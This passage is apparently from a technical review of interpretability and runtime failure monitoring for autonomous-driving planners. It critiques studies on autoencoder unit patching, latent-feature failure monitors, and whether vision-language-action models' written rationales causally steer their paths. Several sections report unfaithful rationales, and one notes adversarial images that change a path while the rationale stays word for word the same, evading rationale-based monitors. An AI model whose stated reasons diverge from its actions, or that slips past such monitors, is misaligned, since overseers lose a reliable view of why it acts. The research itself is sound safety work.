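A reduction of 3.44% from 1.40 metres is about 5 centimetres. Most of it comes from having a correction module at all, since the randomly initialised encoder achieved a 2.86% reduction. The autoencoder therefore adds about 0.6 percentage points, or less than a centimetre. The team gives a single figure for each version, with no spread over repeated runs, so a gap this small could be due to chance. They used the same validation data to decide when to stop training and to report the results, which tends to make results look better than they are. All the tests were open-loop, as the paper acknowledges.

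### Tracing units to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard placed their autoencoder at a later point, directly before the module that scores candidate paths. They used two existing planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS suits this because it has a separate output, or head, for each aspect of driving, such as collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Every candidate path has its own latent features there, so a unit can be active for one path and inactive for another in the same scene.

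They named units by looking at the frames that activated them most. Unit 162, for example, responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active, which shows that the planner had detected the option to turn left. It lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight on.

To measure such contributions systematically, they used two methods from research on language models. **Activation patching** replaces an internal value during a run and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual form, in which the new value comes from a run on a different input. Motzkus and Bernhard used the unit's average over the dataset instead. For a unit with activity *z*, average z̄ and a head's score *f*,

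exact effect = f(z) − f(z̄)

with everything else unchanged. The method needs a separate run for every unit, which is slow. **Attribution patching** estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = (∂f/∂z) · (z − z̄)

The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Suppose a collision penalty equals z², where z is a unit's activity, and the unit has an activity of 3 and an average of 1. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimated effect is 6 × 2 = 12, but the exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in language models to the layers after the patched value. Their correction also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. In this example, it subtracts 4 from the estimate, which gives the exact effect of 8.

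Motzkus and Bernhard used attribution patching to rank all the units and activation patching to check the highest-ranked ones. For each head, they then kept the links stronger than a set fraction of the strongest link. This method can miss important units, because activation patching never tests a unit that attribution patching wrongly ranks low. How often that happens depends on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.089) between the effects estimated by attribution patching and the exact effects from activation patching in one robot-control model. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report such a comparison for GTRS.

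Motzkus and Bernhard applied the method to a group of units that respond to a car ahead, and found that these units affected every head, including the one for traffic lights. They attribute this to causal confusion, since a close car ahead often means a junction or a red light, and the planner may have learned to use one as a sign of the other. Activation patching shows that the units influence the traffic-light score, but not that they respond only to the car. A unit that people named after its top ten frames might also respond to red lights, because red lights and waiting cars appear together in those frames too. Editing only the car out of the image, and then only the light, would distinguish between the two explanations.

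### Suppressing three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. Unit 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71 were closely related to it. They set all three units to zero in every scene and scored the new paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes. Higher is better for every score in the table.

| Score | Autoencoder inserted | Three units set to zero | Change |
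|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision within bounds | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | +0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The fairer baseline is the original planner, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, so the net gain is about 0.07. That gain is hard to interpret because inserting an autoencoder changes the score even when no unit is suppressed. In that condition, the top-k versions that Motzkus and Bernhard trained had overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552, although each reproduced at least 96% of the variation in the features. The largest version beat the original planner by about 0.03 only by replacing the planner's features with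 imperfect reconstructions.

They also don't mention using separate data to choose the units. If they chose units 177, 59 and 71 using the same scenes on which they then scored the planner, some of the improvement may be specific to those scenes. Choosing the units on half of the recorded drives and scoring the planner on the other half would show whether the improvement holds on other scenes.

The altered planner's lower progress score suggests a simpler explanation for the changes in its other scores. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the planner as more conservative, replacing risky paths with moderate ones. A planner that drives less far will usually leave the road and hit things less often, whatever the suppressed units represented. Two comparisons could test this explanation. One would set three randomly chosen units to zero, and the other would leave the units alone but penalise the candidate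 paths that go furthest. If the second gave the same scores, suppressing the units would have no benefit beyond slowing the planner down.

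## Predicting failures from internal features and from changing rationales

Researchers can also leave a planner unchanged and use its latent features only to predict when it will fail. A runtime failure monitor is a separate program that runs alongside the driving network and scores each frame for the risk that the network's output is wrong. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car can then brake or switch to a fallback.

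Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe frame. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. If a monitor gives two failures scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe frames scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a safe frame. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

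AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each correct one when failures are rare. For example, if ten of 10,000 frames contain failures, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other frames would raise eight correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

### RiskMonitor

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) made an early case for predicting failures from latent features in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to predict whether a planned path would come within a metre of another road user. Its input is the features from which a frozen planner decodes its own path and the paths of other road users.

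For VAD on nuScenes, RiskMonitor had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a hand-written rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped VAD's forecasts of other road users. Giving RiskMonitor the distances between the planned path and those forecasts raised its AUROC to 0.91. These distances come from VAD's outputs, so computing them doesn't require access to the network's internal features. The comparison did not include a monitor trained on the outputs alone, so we can't tell whether the latent features were needed.

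Xiong and colleagues also connected the alarm to the brakes in a simulator of dangerous situations. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 26.5% when the alarm used only latent features, 23.7% when it also used the distances, and 33.3% with the hand-written rule. This test doesn't penalize needless braking, because every scenario is dangerous. On ordinary nuScenes driving, at one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor caught only 34% to 54% of the stretches in which a planner was heading for a collision, depending on the planner.

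### An audit of two networks

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran the missing comparison on two networks. For each network, they trained one monitor on latent features, another on information available outside the network, and a third on both. The monitors are small neural networks with hidden layers, so they can detect more than a linear probe can.

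The first network, LaneSegNet, turns camera images into a map of the lanes. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes lay more than 0.5 metres, on average, from the true lanes they matched. The monitor with latent features had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.825 for a monitor that used only figures describing the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature and confidence.

Using both the outputs and the latent features gave 0.811, slightly worse than the outputs alone. When Advani and colleagues resampled the validation data, the change from adding the features ranged from −0.035 to +0.008. They call a gain resolved only if such a range excludes zero, so adding the features gave no resolved gain. Combining the scores of the two separate monitors gave none either.

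The second network was VAD, tested on nuScenes. The latent features were the 512 numbers from which VAD computes its plan. The rival monitor used 24 numbers describing ego status, the navigation command and the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for five definitions of failure.

| Failure | Latent features | Ego status, command and path | All of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
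| More than 1 m to the side of the driver's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10° from the driver's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
| Touches the road edge where the driver did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The audit's result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In a further test, which defined failure as an ADE above 2 metres or a collision, latent features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.844. This was better than ego status and command (0.753) or path and command (0.815), but worse than ego status, path and command together (0.900).

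### Failures that the path does not define

One objection to the first three rows of the table is that they all compare the planned path with the driver's, so a monitor that sees the planned path already has half of the comparison. For example, if the car is crawling and the plan covers 20 metres in three seconds, the error is probably large whatever is on the road.

Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two rows, whose labels need information missing from the 24 numbers. The distance to vehicles and pedestrians is calculated from their true future positions, and contact with the road edge is determined from a map. On distance, the two monitors performed almost equally, and neither was good. On road-edge contact, the monitor without latent features did better, and adding them brought no clear gain.

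A monitor with no map can predict contact with the road edge, probably because speed, command and path reveal the type of manoeuvre, and some manoeuvres fail more often than others. In the heading test, for example, the command alone had an AUROC of 0.795, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharply curving paths, every monitor was close to chance. A high AUROC can therefore mean that a monitor detects turns but cannot tell a good turn from a bad one.

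The audit undercuts the common inference that a probe has found a hidden warning inside VAD if it can predict VAD's failures. The probe's success is not evidence of such a warning if the car's speed and planned path predict the failures just as well. The audit does not prove that latent features are useless for monitoring, because it covers only two networks and open-loop tests. The combined VAD monitor also had 536 inputs and often did slightly worse than the 24-input monitor, which suggests that the extra inputs made it harder to train and could have hidden a small benefit.

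Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make the best closed-loop case for latent features. They let three planners drive in CARLA and trained linear probes on the planners' latent features to predict a collision, a traffic-rule violation or a departure from the route within the next two seconds. For VAD, the probes had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.810 for the best of the rival monitors, which measured how much recent plans and controls had changed. The gaps for UniAD and DriveTransformer were about 0.12.

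The probe was not compared with a monitor trained on ego status, command and path, the combination that performed best in the audit. For DriveTransformer, the probe relied most on the features describing the car itself. Deleting these cut the share of failures it warned of from 68% to 41%, while deleting the map features made almost no difference. The car features may hold little more than the car's speed and intended path, which a simpler monitor could use directly.

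### Rationales in noise, fog and poor light

A monitor can also watch a VLA's rationale. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, tested whether a change in the rationale signals a problem with the planned path. They used NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a VLA with 10 billion parameters that writes a short rationale and plans a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds.

They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with eight corruptions: four levels of random noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and dense fog. Each corrupted run used the same random seed as the clean one, so random sampling could not explain any difference between the two. This gave 15,968 pairs of runs.

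Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a rationale as changed if even one word differed, because softer measures can miss a reversal. For example, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, yet they call for different driving. Under this rule, 34% of the rationales changed.

When the rationale changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These are not average distances. The measure is

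shift = √(Σ_t ‖p_t − p′_t‖²)

where *p_t* is the planned position at point *t* with clean images and *p′_t* is the position with corrupted ones. Because it adds up all 64 points, a path that moves by 1 metre everywhere has a shift of √64 = 8 metres. Spread evenly, the two results correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. That is still a fivefold difference, but neither path is 20 metres off the road.

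The same caution applies to the study's threshold for an unsafe run, a shift of more than 5 metres. The study describes such a shift as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but moving every point by 0.6 metres is enough to reach the threshold. A shifted path is also not necessarily worse. Under the heaviest noise, the ADE from the recorded driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres.

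As an alarm, a changed rationale worked best when the images were nearly clean:

| Corruption | Large shifts caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Dense fog | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| Heaviest noise | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |
| All eight corruptions | 64.7% | 10.2% | 0.773 |

Over all eight, about a third of the large shifts happened under a rationale that had not changed by a word.

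The rationale and the path may change together because of a common cause, such as noise that hides the car in front, without the words influencing the plan. The study acknowledges that its evidence is correlational. It is also unclear how many of the changed rationales differ in meaning. *Lost in Fog* treats harmless paraphrases as negligible because 98.9% of the changed rationales had a different action word or object. But a follow-up by Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), *When and How Severely*, found that 71% of the changed rationales kept the same category of action, and it calls these surface rewrites.

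The follow-up also found almost no correlation (−0.027) between how much the wording changed and how far the path moved. The path shifted no more when the rationale was completely rewritten than when it was partly edited. Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this to mean that the model switches between a few distinct decisions. The result fits equally well with a rationale that changes whenever the images disturb the model, whatever the new words are.

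*ReasonBreak* (2026) found a weaker link between changes in the rationale and changes in the path when the corruption was in the model's text input instead of its images. Either one often changed a lot while the other changed little.

### Switching the rationales off

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran Alpamayo R1 without rationales. The ADE was lower with rationales in all nine conditions, including the clean one, and 11.8% lower on average (2.06 metres against 2.33). The improvement was largest for lane changes.

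The study acknowledges a confound in this test. The team switched off the rationales by cutting the text allowance from 512 tokens (word fragments) to one, so the path generator had to work from text that broke off as soon as it started, which may never have happened in training. The higher error could come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the lack of reasoning. According to the study, better controls would be to instruct the model not to reason or to replace the rationale with meaningless text of the same length.

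Even a well-controlled version of this test would show only that writing some text helps. To find out whether the rationale's content matters, researchers have to edit it, as Manalu and colleagues did.

### No clean run on the road

The alarm in *Lost in Fog* needs two runs of the same scene, one with clean images and one with corrupted images. A car in fog has only the foggy images, so it has no original rationale to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest two substitutes, neither of which they tested. The car could compare rationales from one moment to the next, but a rationale should change when a pedestrian steps out, so the monitor would also have to know whether the scene had changed. Alternatively, a small classifier could learn to predict large shifts from the rationale's latent features. It would need the same comparison with ego status and planned path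 that the audit applied to VAD.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Say the Same, Act Differently* that small, deliberately designed changes to the camera images can alter an Alpamayo model's path while its rationale stays word for word the same. Watching for changes in the rationale would also fail in these cases.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) needs no clean run because it compares the two outputs of a single run. Its monitor checks whether the path planned by Alpamayo 1.5 carries out the manoeuvre described in the rationale. If the rationale is "stop for the pedestrian" but the path drives on, the monitor can raise an alarm. But if the model misses the pedestrian, writes "keep lane, the road is clear" and drives on, the two outputs agree and the check passes. The researchers therefore judged the reliability of the rationales separately, by hand, for 150 pairs of rationale and path.

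## Whether written reasons steer vision-language-action driving models

A model's written rationale can match its planned path without having influenced it, because the model may derive both from the same images and ego status. To test whether the rationale affects the path, researchers have to change the rationale and see whether the path changes too. Studies since October 2025 have done this in several ways, with partly conflicting results.

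### From commentary to control

Wayve, a self-driving company in London, announced LINGO-1 in September 2023. Its press release, *Robot car talk*, describes the model as an "open-loop driving commentator" that can explain the reasoning behind driving actions and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve trained it on commentary from expert drivers, who explained their own actions as they drove, whereas the BDD-X annotators had to guess at another driver's reasons. But a human driver's reasons for slowing down are not those of Wayve's driving network, and nothing in the release suggests that LINGO-1's words could change the steering. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the model was "not perfect".

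Its successor, LINGO-2, also drives. In an announcement carried by Automotive World, Wayve says the model links vision, language and action to help "explain and determine driving behavior". Language was meant to influence the driving as well as describe it.

Waymo's EMMA generates language and driving plans in one system, and Manalu and colleagues count it among the models whose developers offer generated reasoning as an explanation of driving decisions. NVIDIA makes the strongest claim by calling the rationales of its Alpamayo 1.5 model "Chain-of-Causation". The model outputs one with each path, such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones".

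### Three routes from words to path

A rationale can influence the path only if the part of the model that generates the path receives it in some form. Manalu and colleagues, who work at the South Korean institute KAIST, tested four models with three different routes:

| Model | Form of the rationale | What the path generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | structured reasoning in several steps | the whole text, which the path continues |
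| ORION | several rounds of questions and answers | the features of one planning token |
| Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 | one sentence | latent features of the language model that wrote the sentence |

AutoVLA generates a path as a sequence of small movements from a fixed vocabulary, the same way it generates words. Each movement depends on everything earlier in the sequence, including the rationale, so changing the rationale directly changes the input from which AutoVLA computes the path. ORION's planner receives the features of a planning token rather than the written words, so the words can affect the planner only by changing those features. Alpamayo generates its path with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a path, guided by the language model's features.

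Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planning module does not take the reasoning as input, so the text cannot affect how the car drives. They also left out Impromptu VLA because it fills in a fixed template instead of writing a reason for the particular scene.

Even when a model can use its written rationale to choose a path, it may not do so. In training, the images, ego status and rationale usually all indicate the same path, so the model can learn to rely on any of them.

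### Five edits to the rationale

Manalu and colleagues let each model write its rationale, edited the text, and had the model plan again from the same images with the same random seed. They used five edits:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with an equal number of meaningless tokens, such as full stops.
- **Swap** puts in the decision sentence from a different scene.
- **Mistake** uses a language model to rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" for a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" for a truck on the left.
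- **Negate** uses a fixed template, which turns a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian into one about a clear path.

A path may shift slightly after any change of wording. The team therefore also had a language model paraphrase each rationale without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = ADE(path after edit, original path) − ADE(path after paraphrase, original path)

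Here the ADE compares two paths from the same model, so a large value means a large change, not necessarily worse driving. The team divided each effect by the change in the path from blanking the cameras, to put the effects on a common scale. For example, if a negated rationale moves the path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres and blank cameras move it by 3 metres, the effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 metres, or 20% of the camera effect.

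The subtraction can understate the effect of meaning. If new wording alone moves the path 0.3 metres sideways and the new meaning moves it 0.4 metres forwards, the total shift is 0.5 metres. Subtracting the 0.3 metres due to wording leaves 0.2 metres, half the true effect of the meaning.

The team ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds language annotations to nuScenes recordings, and AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models on 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings. The table gives each effect as a share of the camera effect.

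| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

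AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether the rationale contains meaningful text. Replacing the rationale with full stops changes AutoVLA's path much more than reversing the decision it states. Both models normally plan after writing text, so part of this effect may come from the unfamiliar input, as in the test that cut Alpamayo R1's rationales short.

The amount of text edited also differed between models. In the Alpamayo models, the edits changed the whole sentence. In AutoVLA, they changed only the block that states the action and its reason, so the rest of the reasoning could still point to the original action. In ORION, they changed the justification that follows the recommended action, but apparently not the recommendation itself. The unedited text may partly explain why AutoVLA and ORION responded weakly to a changed decision.

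Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Each of the three edits that change the decision moves the model's path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the rationale moves it no more than a paraphrase does. A wrong rationale can mislead the model, but removing the right one has little effect, probably because it repeats what the path generator already gets from the images. This resembles the invented planner that brakes for either a lit lamp or a hazard, where removing only one of the two changes nothing.

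### How much a rationale could move the path

The camera effect is a convenient reference point, but a rationale could have a larger effect. With blank cameras, a model still receives its speed and recent motion and can plan to carry on. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and an edit changes "keep going" to "stop". If the car followed the edit by braking evenly to a halt over the 6.4 seconds that an Alpamayo path covers, the ADE between the two paths would be about 11 metres, more than three times the camera effect. If an edit changed a small nudge to the left into one to the right, following it fully might move the path by a metre or less.

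Among the edits that change the decision, the largest effect is Alpamayo 1.5's 19%, an average of 0.64 metres over all its scenes. The same average could come from paths that fully followed the new words in a few scenes and did not change in the rest, or from a slight shift in every path. The average also does not show whether the paths moved in the direction the new words implied.

The edits seem to have mainly changed the car's speed. The end of Alpamayo 1.5's path moved 2.09 metres, about three times the average shift. Steady extra braking or acceleration would produce roughly that ratio, because the gap between the paths grows with the square of the time. A brief nudge around an obstacle would leave little difference at the end.

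A rationale may also be true even if editing it barely changes the model's plan. If a model detects a pedestrian and uses the same visual features both to write "slow down for the pedestrian" and to plan to slow down, the rationale correctly names the cause but has no effect on the plan. Ignoring a false rationale may even be good driving, since a planner that brakes at a green light because someone has typed "the light is red" would be dangerous. Editing the rationale tests whether it affects the plan, but testing whether it names the plan's real causes requires changing the scene.

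### Removing the object that the rationale names

Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA by erasing the object that a model's rationale named as the reason for its decision. They removed it from every frame and camera view in which it appeared, then had the model generate a new rationale and path. Five people rated three editing tools, and the team chose the one that also removed shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which a trace still revealed the object, such as glare from a removed car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

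The new rationales consistently left out the erased object. This is reassuring but a minimal requirement, since citing an object no longer visible in the scene would be a hallucination. The paths did not always change to match the rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original rationale was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the team erased the truck, the rationale was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

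The team found these mismatches by inspecting the outputs by hand and gives no rate, so the test shows that they occur but not how often. The test also shows more about the rationale than about whether the truck caused the original path. To establish that the truck was the cause, the team would need to measure how much the path changed in each scene and run a control edit, such as erasing an object that the rationale did not mention.

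### Whether an end point can register a nudge

In a test without edits, the KAIST team selected scenes in which a model committed to the left or the right in its own rationale, then checked which side of the car's starting line its path ended on.

| Model | Recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between median end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
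| Alpamayo R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

The gap is the sideways distance between the typical end points after "left" and after "right". Both Alpamayo models' paths match their stated directions only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Manalu and colleagues conclude that these models' stated directions do not reliably describe their paths.

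The measure is poorly suited to the study's examples from Alpamayo, which are nudges around trucks or barricades that might shift the car by half a metre. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, staying in its lane takes it 96² / (2 × 1,000) = 4.6 metres to the right. If it nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends 4.1 metres to the right, and the test records a contradiction. On a straight road, a car that moves around some cones and returns to the centre of its lane may end on either side.

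The tiny gap between the median end points is no better as evidence. If bends in the road scatter the end points with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the 155 scenes divide equally between left and right, chance alone would shift the gap by about a metre. A lasting half-metre nudge in each direction would shift it by the same amount. The study describes no correction for the shape of the road, so we can't tell from the Alpamayo figures whether the nudges happened.

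AutoVLA's high agreement between text and path has a different weakness. A gap of 7 metres suggests real turns, which a path's end point captures well. But AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and on nuScenes these instructions are based on where the recorded car went. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without the text influencing the path. This would explain why they agree so well even though editing the text barely changes the path.

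A fairer test would compare two paths planned for the same scene, one after "nudge left" and one after "nudge right", at the point where the car passes the obstacle. The bend affects both paths equally, so it cancels out.

### Training without images or reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) reached a broader conclusion in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training models with different kinds of information missing. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings with a simulator. Each sample keeps the images separate from the "textual priors", which are the ego status, the car's recent positions and the navigation goal.

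The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the training rationales. It received the correct positions of objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain that path as if predicting it. The rationales are therefore after-the-fact justifications by design, although a model trained on them writes its rationale before its path.

The team fine-tuned the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, on several versions of the data. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans. In the closed-loop test, other road users did not react to the car.

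| Images | Rationale | Textual priors | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | all | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| yes | no | all | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| no | no | all | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| yes | yes | no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| yes | yes | navigation goal only | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| yes | yes | none | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the rationale, or both the rationale and the images, made no difference, but removing the priors severely harmed planning. In their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, Song and colleagues hypothesize that planning relies mainly on the priors and that the rationale is a by-product of training that does not determine the decision. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good plans did not change this pattern.

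Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons involve differently trained models, so they cannot show whether one model's path depends on its own words. Song and colleagues, however, did edit a model's finished rationale, replacing the driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score stayed at 92.4. The score also stayed at 92.4 when they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene.

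As with the planners without cameras on nuScenes, these scores tell us more about the benchmark than about rationales in general. A rationale about a cyclist cannot raise the score if seeing the cyclist does not raise it. The result supports the decoupling hypothesis for ordinary driving, but a fair test would need scenes where the past and the navigation goal are not enough to determine what to do. A path may also change noticeably and still get nearly the same score.

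The team then looked for reliance on the priors directly. They added a small false sideways velocity to the car's reported motion and compared the shift in the end of the path with the drift that the false velocity would cause:

relative effect = ‖p − p′‖ / (δ · v · T)

Here *p* and *p*′ are the end points before and after the change, *v* is the car's speed, *T* is the planning time and δ is the size of the false velocity as a share of *v*. At 10 metres per second, with δ = 0.1 and a three-second plan, the drift would be 3 metres. A model that ignored the false velocity would score 0, and one that followed it exactly would score 1. The trained model scored 2.17, so it overreacted. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no driving training, scored 1.35.

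Giving the model a false velocity provides only weak evidence of a shortcut, as with the false speeds in the tests of VAD. Reversing the car's recent positions, so that a move from the left became a move from the right, reveals more about the rationale. In every case the team inspected, the model's rationale followed the images and gave the correct direction, while its planned path followed the reversed positions and went the wrong way.

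The evidence from attention weights was less clear. While generating the path, the model's last layer put 27% of its attention on the priors, 19% on the rationale and under 2% on the images. The team interprets this as near-total reliance on the priors, but the rationale's share is not negligible, and attention weights show what a layer draws on, not what changes the output.

### Questions about causes

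Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked whether models understand what causes a car's behaviour, and whether that understanding shows up in their paths. They sorted the visible objects in 850 nuScenes scenes into three kinds:

- An **active** object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different. A green light at a junction is an example.
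- A **dormant** object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second through a single move of its own, like a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing.
- A **distractor** is visible but has no plausible effect, like a car parked on the far side of the road.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 used camera images, an overhead map and the recorded motion of other road users to draft a graph of these relations for each scene. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the graphs, mostly by relabelling a supposed cause as a distractor. Language models and fixed rules then produced 7,285 questions from the graphs. The questions cover what caused the car's behaviour, what would happen after a change such as the light turning red, and whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. An independent annotator checked 365 of the questions and disagreed with three of the answers.

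The benchmark also has reference paths for 1,000 of the questions. A language model proposed how the scene would change and placed points for the car's new path, while software checked collisions, lanes and whether the motion was physically possible. A final audit rejected 177 of 1,177 candidates. Each reference path is only one reasonable response, because nobody can replay a real street with a different traffic light. A model that responded sensibly in another way would still have a large error.

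Of the thirteen models tested, Cosmos-Reason2, a general-purpose vision-language model, scored highest at 70.6%. The best driving VLA, Impromptu VLA, scored 69.3%, and guessing would give 45.8%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although it was built on a model from the Cosmos-Reason family. Some of these low scores may reflect answer format more than understanding, because the scoring software marked any answer it could not parse as wrong. ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, and Chembu and colleagues attribute this to unreadable answers.

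Across the thirteen models, the accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the error of the ordinary planned path. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. This gives no evidence that models that answer better also drive better, but with only thirteen models, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares models with each other, so it cannot show whether a given model's path depends on its own reasoning. Even if every model based its path on its reasoning, one could answer questions better than another and still draw its path less precisely.

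The reference paths address that question more directly. The models were given the changed premise in words and had to plan for it. ORION's path barely differed from its ordinary path in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD adapted best, clearly changing its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that kept to its path was following its images rather than a sentence that contradicted them, which is what most engineers would want on the road.

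The team also injected contradictory rationales, but in only one scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five replacements called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, speeding up, turning left and turning right. With images and ego history available, the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 and another driving VLA, OpenREAD, hardly changed. OpenREAD's paths spread apart when the team hid the images, and further when they also hid the ego history, but Alpamayo's did not spread apart in either case. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the rationale is functionally decorative, but one scene is weak evidence for that.

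### Words that make a model cautious

The studies so far examined whether words influence decisions too little. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, describe words that strongly influence decisions, but in the wrong way. They fine-tuned five general-purpose vision-language models, with one to seven billion parameters, on videos that include accidents, to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model wrote a counterfactual explanation before deciding, for example that the accident would not have happened if a certain car had not pulled out. The other version went straight from a description of the scene to the decision.

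Writing the explanation made the models more cautious. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on clips where stopping was right, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on clips where keeping speed was right. The shift persisted after reinforcement learning.

If the explanations had taught the model to recognise causes, masking the cause of an accident should change its decision more often than masking something irrelevant. Oh and Lee found instead that, with explanations, the model changed its decision in 52.4% of clips when they masked the accident-causing object, 54.6% when they masked an irrelevant object and 51.9% when they masked background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. The 51.9% rate for background masking also suggests that the model's decisions were unstable under almost any edit.

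They then added sentences to videos of normal driving that required neither stopping nor slowing. The table gives the share of videos in which the same model's decision was still to stop or slow.

| Added text | Model without explanations | Model with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 69.0% |
| About a hazard | 33.3% | 72.3% |
| Harmless | 28.3% | 78.8% |

The model with explanations became more cautious after harmless text than after a warning, so it was not responding to the warning's meaning. Oh and Lee describe the explanations as a linguistic shortcut that changes which actions the model favours without linking those actions to their visible causes.

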